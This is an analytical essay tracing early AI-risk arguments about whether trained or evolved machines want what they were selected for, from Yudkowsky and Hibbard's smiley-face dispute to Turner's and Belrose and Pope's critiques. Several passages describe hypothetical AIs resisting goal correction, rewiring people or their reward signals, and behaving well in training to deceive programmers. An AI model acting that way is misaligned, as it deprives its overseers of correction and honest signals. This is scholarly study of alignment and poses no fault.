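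Yudkowsky's low opinion of evolution as a designer also counts against reading the optimum claim into his work. *Thou Art Godshatter* cites the human retina, which is built backward, as something no engineer would have designed. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he calls natural selection slower and less efficient than a human brain, and finds it remarkable that selection works at all.

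### Selection in the 2008 chapter

In his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky uses evolution mainly to show how people misjudge processes that don't work like human minds. Many biologists before the 1960s expected natural selection to produce results that people would find nice, and invented elaborate reasons why it would. They reasoned from the result they wanted, which had no bearing on what natural selection would produce. Yudkowsky warns readers not to invent similar reasons why a powerful AI would be friendly.

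Another example is the bug-eyed monster that carries off a woman in a torn dress on old science-fiction covers. A different evolutionary history would presumably have given a giant insect a taste for other giant insects. An alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no reason to re-engineer itself to like soft skin, unless natural selection happened to give it a desire to acquire new tastes. A defender of the artist might say that the aliens would discover how nice soft skin is and choose to change, but like Omohundro's chess robot, they would judge the change by what they want now, wherever their tastes came from.

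Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky describes natural selection as the extreme case of building intelligence with vast computation and no understanding, and says more powerful computers would make it easier for people to do something similar. He also discusses evolutionary programming, which breeds code by mutation and selection. He expects the technique to become more powerful, but it "does not precisely preserve the optimization target in the generated code". The code usually does what its makers asked in the circumstances they tested, but it may also do something else. He therefore considers the technique unsuitable for Friendly AI, which needs the kind of invariant he described in 2004.

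## What the texts say about goals learned from examples and reward

Yudkowsky advised against breeding an AI, but he wanted a Friendly AI to learn what Friendliness was. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he divided this into three problems. *Content* means getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* means getting it to learn Friendliness, and *structure* means getting it to want to learn Friendliness. He considered only the structural problem unique to Friendly AI. He thought acquisition was probably harder, but researchers would have to solve it anyway before they could build an AI clever enough to need Friendliness.

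He wrote that with an excellent structure, programmers might not need a theory of ethics. They could answer the AI's questions about real and imaginary decisions, and the AI could generalize from their answers and ask for their reasons. Even someone who answered on gut instinct might produce the same AI as an expert. He stressed "might" because an AI with no idea of which lessons to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

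### A goal the AI could be wrong about

A maximizer can have a reason to resist learning goals from examples and reward. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to delete the third. The AI stops them for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot refuses to take up checkers.

His solution was to make the supergoals uncertain through what he called *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, just as its idea of the sky is a hypothesis about the actual sky. It can then use what the programmers tell it as evidence.

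In his example, the AI starts out 90% confident that some action X is Friendly. It expects the programmers to object 90% of the time if X is unFriendly, but only once in 10,000 times if X is Friendly. If they do object, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(unFriendly | objection) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

A one-sentence objection from a programmer takes the AI from 90% confidence that X is Friendly to 99.9% confidence that it isn't, because the AI would hardly ever expect to hear that objection if X were Friendly. This only works if the programmers are honest. If they keep claiming to be 99% sure but are wrong one time in five, the AI will learn to treat "99%" as 80%.

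Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep asking its programmers questions. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually lowers every option equally, so it doesn't affect the choice, but it matters when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI unsure between two descriptions has a 90% chance of settling on the right one if it asks, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. It asks because asking has the higher expected fulfillment. The AI is therefore willing to learn because it maximizes utility at run time, and nobody has to reward it for being teachable.

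A comic dialogue in the document illustrates what happens without this structure. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and it rejects his correction because accepting it would mean fewer copies. He tries again with an AI whose higher goal is for him to be satisfied with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible. Only the last version, which has external reference and several other safeguards, asks what he meant.

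Attaching probabilities to supergoals does not by itself give an AI external reference. Yudkowsky warned that if a system had only this feature, its supergoals would probably become "mere proxies for whichever events or signals can adjust the supergoals" unless someone defined the system very carefully. Such an AI might want the words "You have been Friendly" to arrive from the keyboard, whether or not it had been Friendly.

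To teach an AI to consider what a programmer is thinking and not just what she types, he proposed using *trainable differences*, cases where two concepts that usually go together don't. For example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. The correction changes the text but not what she meant, so the AI can learn to tell her intention from her keystrokes. Later she might correct a mistake of fact, which would teach the AI that her thoughts can also be wrong. Robot B's builder could have used the method by hanging lamps well away from the chargers in most of the test layouts.

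Yudkowsky assumed that a set of lessons could fit several goals, and that the teachers would have to work to rule out the wrong ones. The method would be pointless if an AI always came to want what its teachers were trying to reward.

In June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*. Six days later, he added that he couldn't think of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

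### Reinforcement that leaves the goal alone

The 2001 document also has a section on reinforcement, but Yudkowsky doesn't use the word to mean training by reward, as it now usually suggests. He imagines a simple AI alone in a room at night during a thunderstorm, with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. For some reason it wants a loud noise, which it values at 100. It has noticed that flashes of light come shortly before loud noises, and that brighter flashes come before louder ones. It is 80% confident that flashes cause noise, and it can make a flash with the monitor, an action it values at -1.

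If the hypothesis is true, a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. The first flash is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, or 75 after subtracting 1 for the flash itself. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing.

Consider 100 equally likely cases before the test. The hypothesis is true in 80 of them, and a noise would follow in 76 of those. It is false in the other 20, where no noise would follow. Silence leaves 4 cases in which the hypothesis is true and 20 in which it is false, so the AI's confidence falls to 4/24, or about 17%. Ignoring the small chance that real lightning strikes at the same moment, the rest of the experiment goes as follows:

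| | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Value of another flash, after cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first try | 80% | 75 |
| After one silent flash | 17% | 14.8 |
| After two silent flashes | 1% | −0.06 |

After the second failure the AI gives up. Yudkowsky's point is that it doesn't need anything like pain or frustration to make it stop.

Throughout the experiment, the AI values a loud noise at 100. Failure changes its belief about how to get one, but not its goal. A training process that punished flashes for making no noise would instead alter the AI or replace it with a version that flashed less. It would be an open question what the resulting AI wanted. Yudkowsky's "Bayesian reinforcement" is part of how a finished agent chooses, so it is not a claim about how the agent's goals are produced.

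He did consider goals that people train into a machine, in a table of assumptions that a designer should or shouldn't rely on. He used "conservative" as an engineer would. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but someone designing the bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic. He listed "Persistent training; mental inertia; self-opaque neural nets" among the insufficiently conservative assumptions. This describes an AI that can't fully rewrite its own goals or resist changes to them, so whatever the programmers train into it stays there. He wanted designers to assume instead that the AI understands its goal system and can change it at will. In that case, a change by the programmers will last only if the AI's own beliefs about its goals support it.

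Yudkowsky planned for a network that could read and edit its own connections in order to leave a safety margin, not because he was forecasting one. He didn't deny that someone might build a network that couldn't, but he regarded that as the easier case. His 2001 design therefore provides little evidence about what he thought training would do to a system that could not examine itself.

### Goertzel's worry about drift

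The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that a learned idea of Friendliness would survive repeated self-modification. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), posted at Yudkowsky's request, contains a draft about Novamente, an AI that Goertzel and his colleagues were designing. Its goals formed a network with no fixed hierarchy, but Goertzel thought he could still make Friendliness dominate by constantly feeding activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to represent its other goals as special cases of that one.

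He was less sure that the goal would keep its meaning. If the AI makes a small mistake while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will use that poorer judgment to guide the next rewrite, which may make the problem worse. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of damaging the AI's judgment and nothing repaired the damage, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites unharmed would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

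Goertzel thought that ordering the AI never to change its concept of Friendliness wouldn't help much. Each concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its links to all the others, so the meaning of Friendliness could change while its label stayed the same. He thought constant contact with Friendly humans might be the only way to keep the concept humanly desirable, since people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions, but he said this wasn't guaranteed to work.

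External reference partly answers Goertzel, because an AI that treats its idea of Friendliness as an estimate has a reason to check it with people. But a bad rewrite could also damage the AI's understanding of their replies. The drift he describes doesn't require a failure of run-time maximization, because the AI may do what best serves its current goal at every step and still become something that its first version would have rejected.

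### The tank classifier

By the time of the global-risk chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) was writing less about how to teach an AI and more about how teaching goes wrong. He writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly as long as people know they don't know. He was more afraid of researchers who wrongly believed their AI would be friendly. He describes two ways of making this mistake. In a philosophical failure, people program in the wrong thing, such as a political system they expect to make everyone happy. In a technical failure, the program doesn't do what its makers think it does.

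His example of technical failure is a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 photos of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set until it labeled them all correctly, then tested it on the other half, which it also labeled correctly. The Pentagon soon returned the network, complaining that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

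Yudkowsky warns in a note that the story may be apocryphal, because he could find no first-hand report of it. He adds that such failures are a major concern for people who build and test neural networks. The story therefore illustrates this type of failure but is not evidence of how often it happens.

In the story, the network gets a perfect score on every photo the researchers have, including 100 it had never seen, so more thorough training on the same photos couldn't have helped. But the failure doesn't depend on the perfect score. A network that followed the weather and got 94 photos right would have been just as useless to the Pentagon. The argument depends only on a weak production claim, that more than one concept can fit the training examples and training may produce the wrong one. It doesn't depend on the optimum claim, and it gives a reason to doubt the goal-transfer claim.

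In his first reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky describes the problem as a general one for supervised learning "using local search techniques". Supervised learning means learning from labeled examples, and a local search improves a candidate solution by small steps. Such a search can easily stop before reaching the best possible solution, so Yudkowsky was probably not assuming that training always finds the optimum.

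### From smiles to smiley faces

The chapter applies the story to a proposal that Hibbard published in 2001. He wanted to build simple machines that would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate emotional values. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use the predictions as values.

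Yudkowsky asks whether a network trained to recognize smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If it did, a superintelligence that got its values from the network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by doing what its makers asked, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful enough to make its own smiles, it would change its behavior, and by then it might also be able to resist correction.

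In this argument, training first gives the recognizer a concept that includes the wrong things, and an AI then looks for whatever scores highest on that concept. The tank network, which mislabeled photos but didn't try to make the sky cloudy, had only the first problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second part matters. Suppose the recognizer gives a human smile a score of 1 and a molecular smiley face a score of 0.01, and the AI adds up the scores. Eight billion smiling people are worth 8 × 10⁹. If the AI can make 10²⁰ smiley faces, they are worth 10¹⁸, over a hundred million times as much. A nearly correct recognizer can therefore still lead a powerful maximizer to disaster. By contrast, a machine that had only learned a habit of telling jokes, because people used to smile at them, would keep telling jokes. A maximizer that maximized the proportion of people smiling,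 instead of the total score, might also have less use for the smiley faces.

The chapter anticipates the objection that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant. Yudkowsky answers that the AI is its code, not a separate reader who reviews it, so it will act on its makers' intentions only if something in the code makes those intentions matter. External reference was his earlier attempt to write such code.

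### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard read a draft and wrote to Yudkowsky on 5 June 2006 to object. He said he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and wouldn't be fooled by smiley faces. He added that he had since replaced the proposal with a better one.

Hibbard made the new proposal in a 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. It combines several learning processes. One set would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, reinforced by human agreement. Another set would learn how to act, with the recognized happiness as its reward. Because the first set would never stop learning, people could keep correcting it as the world changed. Like Goertzel, Hibbard hoped that continuing contact with people would keep a machine's concepts close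 to theirs.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two proposals. He argued that a young AI would never make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would teach it that they didn't count. Once it could make them, it would be too late to correct it, because the faces would outnumber the frowns of its horrified makers. In his second reply, Yudkowsky applied this argument to the two-layer version. An AI that wanted people to agree with its definition of happiness might build molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

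Hibbard thought this inconsistent. In a message to Yudkowsky on 7 June, he asked whether reinforcement learning was supposed to fail at intelligence or at friendliness. He argued that a system that couldn't tell a person from a smiley face would be too stupid to take over the galaxy. He repeated the objection in his public reply.

Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing *discriminating* from *classifying*. To discriminate between two photos, a machine only has to detect that they differ, which any computer can do by comparing pixels. To classify them, it must assign each to a category, and nothing in a photo determines which category a person has in mind. If the researchers had wanted a cloud detector, they could have used the same photos and labels, and a network that detected tanks would have been the failure. Making the network larger would not have ruled out this kind of mistake.

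So the charge of contradiction fails. A superintelligence could know that smiley faces differ from human smiles, and even that people don't want smiley faces, and still have a goal that either would satisfy. Its intelligence would help it achieve that goal without changing it.

Hibbard's reply of 15 June to Yudkowsky was stronger. People agree about most classifications, and almost everyone would say that a smiley face isn't a human. A sufficiently intelligent mind that is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to classify as they do. Yudkowsky's premise that several concepts fit the examples doesn't show that a good learner will choose a bad one, and he had little basis for estimating how likely that was, since neither man had an algorithm to test.

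But Hibbard's conclusion holds only if the machine extends the human classification correctly to cases it has not been shown, and wants real agreement rather than the signals that usually accompany it. His appeal to human consensus supports the first condition much better than the second. In the same message he defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include natural selection, with survival and reproduction as the reinforcement. That definition makes Yudkowsky's account of human desires a counterexample, because selection reinforced reproduction but produced creatures that want music and use contraception.

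They settled the practical question more easily than the theoretical one. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 quotation because he wanted a passage from a peer-reviewed journal that general readers could follow. He also added a note to the chapter to mention the 2004 proposal and direct readers to both men's replies.

### Counting the concepts

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in an August 2008 blog post and put the argument in more mathematical terms. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept that sorts images into two groups can put each image in either group, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

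In a smaller case, an image of four black-or-white pixels can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". If a teacher labels ten of the sixteen images, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting them still fit every label, differing only on the other six images. The labels don't determine which of the 64 the teacher had in mind, so what the learner does with those six images depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some ways of sorting to others.

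People and machines can generalize from examples despite this count, because their biases strongly favor some concepts. Yudkowsky worried that an AI's biases might not match those of its teachers, especially for a concept shaped by human values. He imagined training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that people now argue about didn't affect the labels. He used the term "magical categories" for simple words, such as "good" or "smile", that people expect to carry all this information into a machine.

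He then supposes that Hibbard succeeds, and the AI's concept covers every expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence with this goal to wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The goal-transfer claim is true for smiles in this case, because the AI has learned exactly the goal its trainers were labeling, but the result is still a catastrophe. Training can therefore succeed and still produce a dangerous machine, if the target is bad and the machine considers every available means of achieving it.

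One commenter took the run-time premise further, arguing that an AI that valued smiles and could think ahead would realize that the smiles it won from its programmers were trivial beside the number it could make later. It would behave well during training mainly to trick them. This is much more than the tank network could do, because it requires a machine that already has a goal during training, understands its situation and compares futures a long way ahead.

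### What the two men assumed about the trained machine

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were both discussing a machine that chooses actions by their predicted results. In 2001, Hibbard described a machine that predicts happiness and uses the predictions as values. In the 2004 paper, he writes that a brain learns a simulation model for tracing how behaviors lead to outcomes. In the blog post, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that one could train a classifier on good things, connect it to an expected utility maximizer and be done, and his objection is to the classifier.

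Hibbard's list of safeguards also makes most sense for a maximizer. He told Yudkowsky that a fair test of his ideas would use an AI that averages people's happiness and gives the dead the lowest possible value, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people. Suppose ten people have a happiness of 8 and two have a happiness of 2. The average is 7, and killing the unhappy two would raise it to 8. If each dead person counts as −10, killing them lowers the average to 5. A machine that only runs habits doesn't need this safeguard, because it won't search for ways to raise the average. Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, since the AI would still have to learn what "happiness" and "people" meant.

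Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about how a machine gets its goal. In Hibbard's first proposal, people first train a recognizer on examples of happiness, and then the larger machine values whatever the recognizer accepts. Yudkowsky disputes the first step but grants the second, so the AI in his argument pursues whatever the recognizer accepts. That is reasonable if engineers install the recognizer as the machine's utility function. But if they only use it to give rewards during training, the finished machine might want something different from both happiness and what the recognizer accepts, much as evolved animals want things other than reproductive success. Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument doesn't cover this possibility and would need an extra premise to do so.

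Hibbard relied more on goal transfer than Yudkowsky did. He wrote to Yudkowsky that the right way to protect people was through an AI's reinforcement values, by designing its motives to produce safe behavior. This treats what a designer rewards and what the machine wants as the same thing, whereas Yudkowsky starts from the ways they can differ. A critic who says the early case for AI risk assumed that trained machines want their training objective would find that assumption more easily in Hibbard's side of the correspondence.

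Hibbard later moved closer to Yudkowsky's concerns without giving up learned values. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes agents that explicitly maximize utility, and it places Yudkowsky's 2001 work at the forefront of warnings about instructions that leave out social norms. Hibbard still argues that an AI should learn human values statistically, because people can't describe them adequately with rules. He also warns that an AI could corrupt the source of its rewards. His remedy is a utility function that judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. An AI that judged tomorrow's world by what people value today would gain nothing by rewiring their brains to be easier to satisfy.

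## How later authors and critics have read these texts

From 2010 on, Yudkowsky restated his case several times, and other people began to summarize and criticize it. By 2022 he had spent two decades answering objections and had watched neural networks overtake other AI methods. His writing from 2022 is good evidence of his view that year, but it counts as evidence about 2001–2008 only where it matches something he wrote during that earlier period.

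### Restatements in 2010 and 2013

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short overview of the institute's position, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) make a claim that Yudkowsky had mostly resisted in his earlier texts. They write that if AIs evolved, selection would favor the ones whose values led them to reproduce as much as possible, and these AIs would rather spend resources on reproduction than on supporting humans. This is a goal-transfer claim, since selection keeps whatever reproduces and the survivors want to reproduce. Three years earlier, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky had explained why evolution did not give people the goal of reproducing as much as possible.

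The two may be compatible. The overview cites a 2004 essay by Nick Bostrom, which its reading list describes as a discussion of pressures toward software minds "aimed solely at reproduction". Such minds might understand reproduction from the start, as early animals could not, so selection would only have to favor the ones that cared about it most. But the overview doesn't state that condition. It also had several authors, so the sentence may not be Yudkowsky's. Its main argument, that an AI may have other uses for the resources people need, doesn't depend on that sentence.

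Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a 2013 discussion. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, answered questions from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky and two machine learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He contrasted this with the architecture someone would choose if they were thinking about safety from the beginning. So by 2013 at least, people at MIRI did not assume that the first powerful AI would look like the one they wanted to build.

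Yudkowsky's own design still had goals that programmers wrote deliberately. He imagined a "meta-utility function", which would tell the AI how to work out its utilities from what it learned about the world. This function is close to the 2001 idea of external reference, in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. He expected getting the function right to be 10% of the work. The other 90% would be getting the rest of the AI right so that the function survived self-improvement.

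Yudkowsky was much more nervous about a process that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps the one that worked best the last thousand times. Steinhardt objected that a system that took things so blindly wouldn't function. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are also what worked the last ten million times, and they function, though they break. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a barrel and the draws are independent, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule, which starts from complete ignorance of the failure rate, gives 1 in 1,002.) But this reasoning no longer applies once an AI has become superintelligent, because its later results are not draws from the same barrel as the earlier ones.

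Yudkowsky's example again involved smiles. In the version from his dispute with Hibbard, engineers install a recognizer of happiness as the machine's values. In the 2013 version, the programmers don't know the AI's goal, only that it made people happy the last 10,000 times. It did this by making them smile, and once it can make smiley faces directly, it makes those instead. Amodei thought such an AI must have a brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had achieved its goals both before and after it gained this ability, and that the programmers had misunderstood it.

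This version covers a case that his 2008 chapter left open, in which people use happiness only to test or reward a machine and it acquires a different goal. The example doesn't require selection to find the best possible system, and it contradicts goal transfer. But it assumes that 10,000 successes came from a planner with a goal, when a large set of habits might also have produced them.

### The vocabulary of 2019

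In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors named these distinctions in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". They call a training process a *base optimizer* and the score it uses the *base objective*. If training produces a system that itself searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally, they call that system a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* means that the base objective fits what people want, and *inner alignment* means that the mesa-objective fits the base objective.

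A base objective is what earlier sections called a training objective, and a mesa-optimizer is roughly a run-time maximizer with an explicit utility function that training happened to produce. Such a system is inner-aligned if the goal-transfer claim is true of it. None of these terms corresponds to the optimum claim, because training can produce a mesa-optimizer whether or not training finds the best possible score.

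People can use this vocabulary to describe the older examples, but it fits some much better than others:

- Omohundro's evolved chess machine fits almost exactly. Selection scores it on games won, and it ends up planning to raise the number in its win counter.
- Human evolution fits loosely. People plan, and mostly not for the spread of their genes, but they don't search for the top score on a single internal objective.
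- The tank classifier doesn't fit. It learned the wrong concept, but it labels photos and plans nothing, so calling it a misaligned mesa-optimizer would add a planner to the story.
- The smiley-face argument of 2006 could go either way. The recognizer learned the wrong concept, but the larger machine pursues exactly the values that engineers gave it, which makes its objective an outer failure.

The translation therefore shows that Yudkowsky and Omohundro had both described a gap between what a process selects for and the goals of the system it produces. It doesn't show that they expected ordinary training to produce hidden planners. Yudkowsky may have come closest to that in 2001, when he remarked that a chess tournament with enormous computing power might produce a superintelligence, though he added that he didn't know what it would be.

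### *AGI Ruin* and the 2025 book

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky also claims that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't create an internal representation of that function which the AI then pursues in new environments (item 16). His evidence is that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness. His theoretical reason is that any real search is limited, and the first solutions it finds that perform well outwardly are not ones that internally pursue the right goal.

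This denies goal transfer outright. His reason also conflicts with the optimum claim, because it relies on a search that keeps what it happens to find first, as Robot B's builder did. Elsewhere on the list he writes that if training did produce an AI that wanted high reward, that AI would also kill people, because it could get more reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. Refuting his argument about one case would therefore not refute his argument about the other.

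Much of Yudkowsky's 2022 argument continues the early texts. Contraception was already an example in 2007, and the remark that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead" restates Omohundro's self-protection argument. The 2022 argument differs in how the planner comes to exist. In the early texts, somebody designs it or it makes itself consistent through self-improvement, whereas in 2022 training improves a system's abilities until it becomes "a powerful inner optimizer". Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks general intelligence has a relatively simple core that training can find, while alignment has no such core. He had stipulated run-time maximization in 2007, but in 2022 he was predicting that training would produce something like it. That prediction requires a claim about what training produces, which his earlier derivations never used.

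Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argue that an AI would steer toward something other than what it was trained for because there are many ways to perform well in training. This applies the lesson of the tank story to a machine's goals. Their position is firmer than Yudkowsky's in the early period, when he allowed that blind selection might eventually leave a chess AI wanting only to win, and that another billion years of evolution might turn people into fitness-maximizers.

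*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the book's central thesis to be that AIs trained by roughly today's methods will have preferences very different from human ones. It objects that this thesis rests on an analogy with evolution, and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could test. The more familiar complaint about the classic arguments is that they assume a trained machine will want what its training rewarded, whereas this reply accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming, on too little evidence, that it won't.

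### Goals and abilities that grow together

Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, examined what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky arguments in a long 2020 interview, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He concentrated on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), along with Yudkowsky's essays and MIRI's white papers, because they were the most detailed and influential versions. He complained that they rarely engage with machine learning. As he remembered it, the chapter of *Superintelligence* on giving AIs goals spends about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning. He also thought that many presentations assume a "brain in the box", a machine of roughly human ability that arrives suddenly in a world that AI had changed little.

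Garfinkel also objects that the arguments assume a machine's abilities could be finished before anyone chose its goals. A thermostat becomes more capable only by getting better at keeping the right temperature, so its ability and its goal improve together. If advanced AI develops this way, an extremely capable machine with a wildly wrong goal should be harder to produce than the classic arguments suggest. Garfinkel's objection is about how such machines are produced, but he doesn't accuse anyone of making the optimum claim. If anything, he expects more goal transfer than Yudkowsky does.

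The charge is partly true of the older texts. Omohundro's chess robot starts with a complete utility function, and he says little about how it learned to play. But in *Creating Friendly AI*, goals and abilities grow together. The AI improves itself because it wants to be Friendly, and it learns what Friendliness means along the way. Yudkowsky assumed this would take careful design, whereas Garfinkel suggests it may happen to a useful extent in ordinary development.

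Amodei had raised something similar in 2013, when he suggested that an AI's safety might correlate with whether it works. Yudkowsky answered that an AI must work to be safe but can work without being safe. He argued that beliefs and values differ because "reality bites back" against a false belief. An AI that thinks things fall upward will make bad predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can detect. If an error changes 10% of its utility function, the other 90% gets no such evidence from the world. In *AGI Ruin* he uses the same idea to argue that training will correct an AI's abilities more reliably than its goals.

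Suppose the earlier chess robot that wanted to capture pieces were bred for wins. As long as captures led to wins, it would become a better player and no test would expose its goal. But a breeder could expose the goal quickly by including positions where a capture loses the game. Breeding can therefore correct a wrong goal when the tests include cases where it leads to different moves from the right one. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest for situations that nobody can test safely, such as an AI's first real opportunity to take control.

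Garfinkel thinks people drew too strong a conclusion from the claims that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal and that gaining power helps achieve most goals. He doesn't reject the claims themselves.

### Turner on reward

Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does in training. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do that, which were probably about trash. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no interest in pressing it.

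Turner quotes reinforcement learning textbooks and says that "many people" share their mistake. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he also quotes *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that "seeks to maximize a reward signal". Turner calls this nonsense. His criticism concerns a strong form of goal transfer, in which the machine's goal is the reward signal itself.

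Turner's 2022 essay also comes closest to charging that people wrongly assume training reaches its optimum. Theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly updates each value using the values of the situations that can follow. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, the agent will eventually cross the world to take it. Turner argues that real agents don't explore everything, and that an agent that tried every action once would soon die. He concludes that the theorems don't apply to real training, "even in spirit".

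Omohundro and Yudkowsky didn't rely on those theorems, and Turner doesn't name either man's work of 2001–2008 in these two essays. Turner also uses two of their arguments. To show that selecting for reward needn't produce a reward optimizer, he points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce fitness optimizers. He also expects an intelligent trash robot to leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would retrain the robot to care about something else, and it would then put away less trash. This is Omohundro's argument about preserving the utility function, and both versions apply only to a machine that compares predicted futures.

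Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* mocks people who treat a loss function as a wish that comes true with enough computing power. In his reply, Turner suspects that Yudkowsky himself thinks of a loss function as a kind of wish. Turner regards it as a tool for changing how a system thinks, so he considers it a category mistake to ask whether it represents the right goal. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, though that isn't the behavior they ultimately want.

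In a comment that Turner quotes, Yudkowsky had written that alignment would be easier if a loss function captured exactly what people wanted. He added that it still wouldn't be easy, because "outer optimization doesn't create good inner alignment". So he wasn't assuming that training transfers the loss function's goal to the system. A milder form of Turner's criticism still applies, since Yudkowsky does judge a loss function by how well it describes the desired result. He takes the same approach in the smiley-face argument, which is mostly about what the recognizer would accept. Turner also prefers evidence from human reward circuitry, which has shaped the values of billions of individuals during their lives. He thinks this process resembles AI training more closely than evolution does.

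The scope of Turner's claim has narrowed. He limited the 2022 essay to model-free policy gradient methods, and in 2025 he added that he hadn't appreciated that pretraining on text could give a system thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning began. He has since stressed that he was writing about the reward signal itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target* disputes the claim even for policy gradients, because training can produce a second learning algorithm inside the system.

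Turner writes that he believed in reward maximization during his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, and that this belief led him to spend thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking. His account is good first-hand evidence that the assumption influenced later research, but it doesn't show that Omohundro or Yudkowsky held it.

### Counting the goals that fit

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. Carlsmith discusses the argument that a well-behaved AI needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. According to this argument, there are "more" schemers, so we should expect training to find one, other things equal.

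They answer the counting argument with a parody. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Functions that fit those examples can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so almost all of them add badly. By the counting argument, training should have produced one of these, but it produced a network that could add. Training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit, so the number of bad ones doesn't show how likely they are.

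Yudkowsky also counted possible concepts in his blog post about the dispute with Hibbard, but only to show how much of what a learner concludes from examples depends on its inductive bias. He did not treat every concept as equally likely. Belrose and Pope's objection is stronger against his next step, the worry that an AI's biases wouldn't suit human values. Supporting that worry requires evidence about what real networks tend to learn, and in 2008 he had little. A defender can answer that researchers tried many methods before finding ones that generalize well, and that nobody has yet found such methods for a superintelligence's goals.

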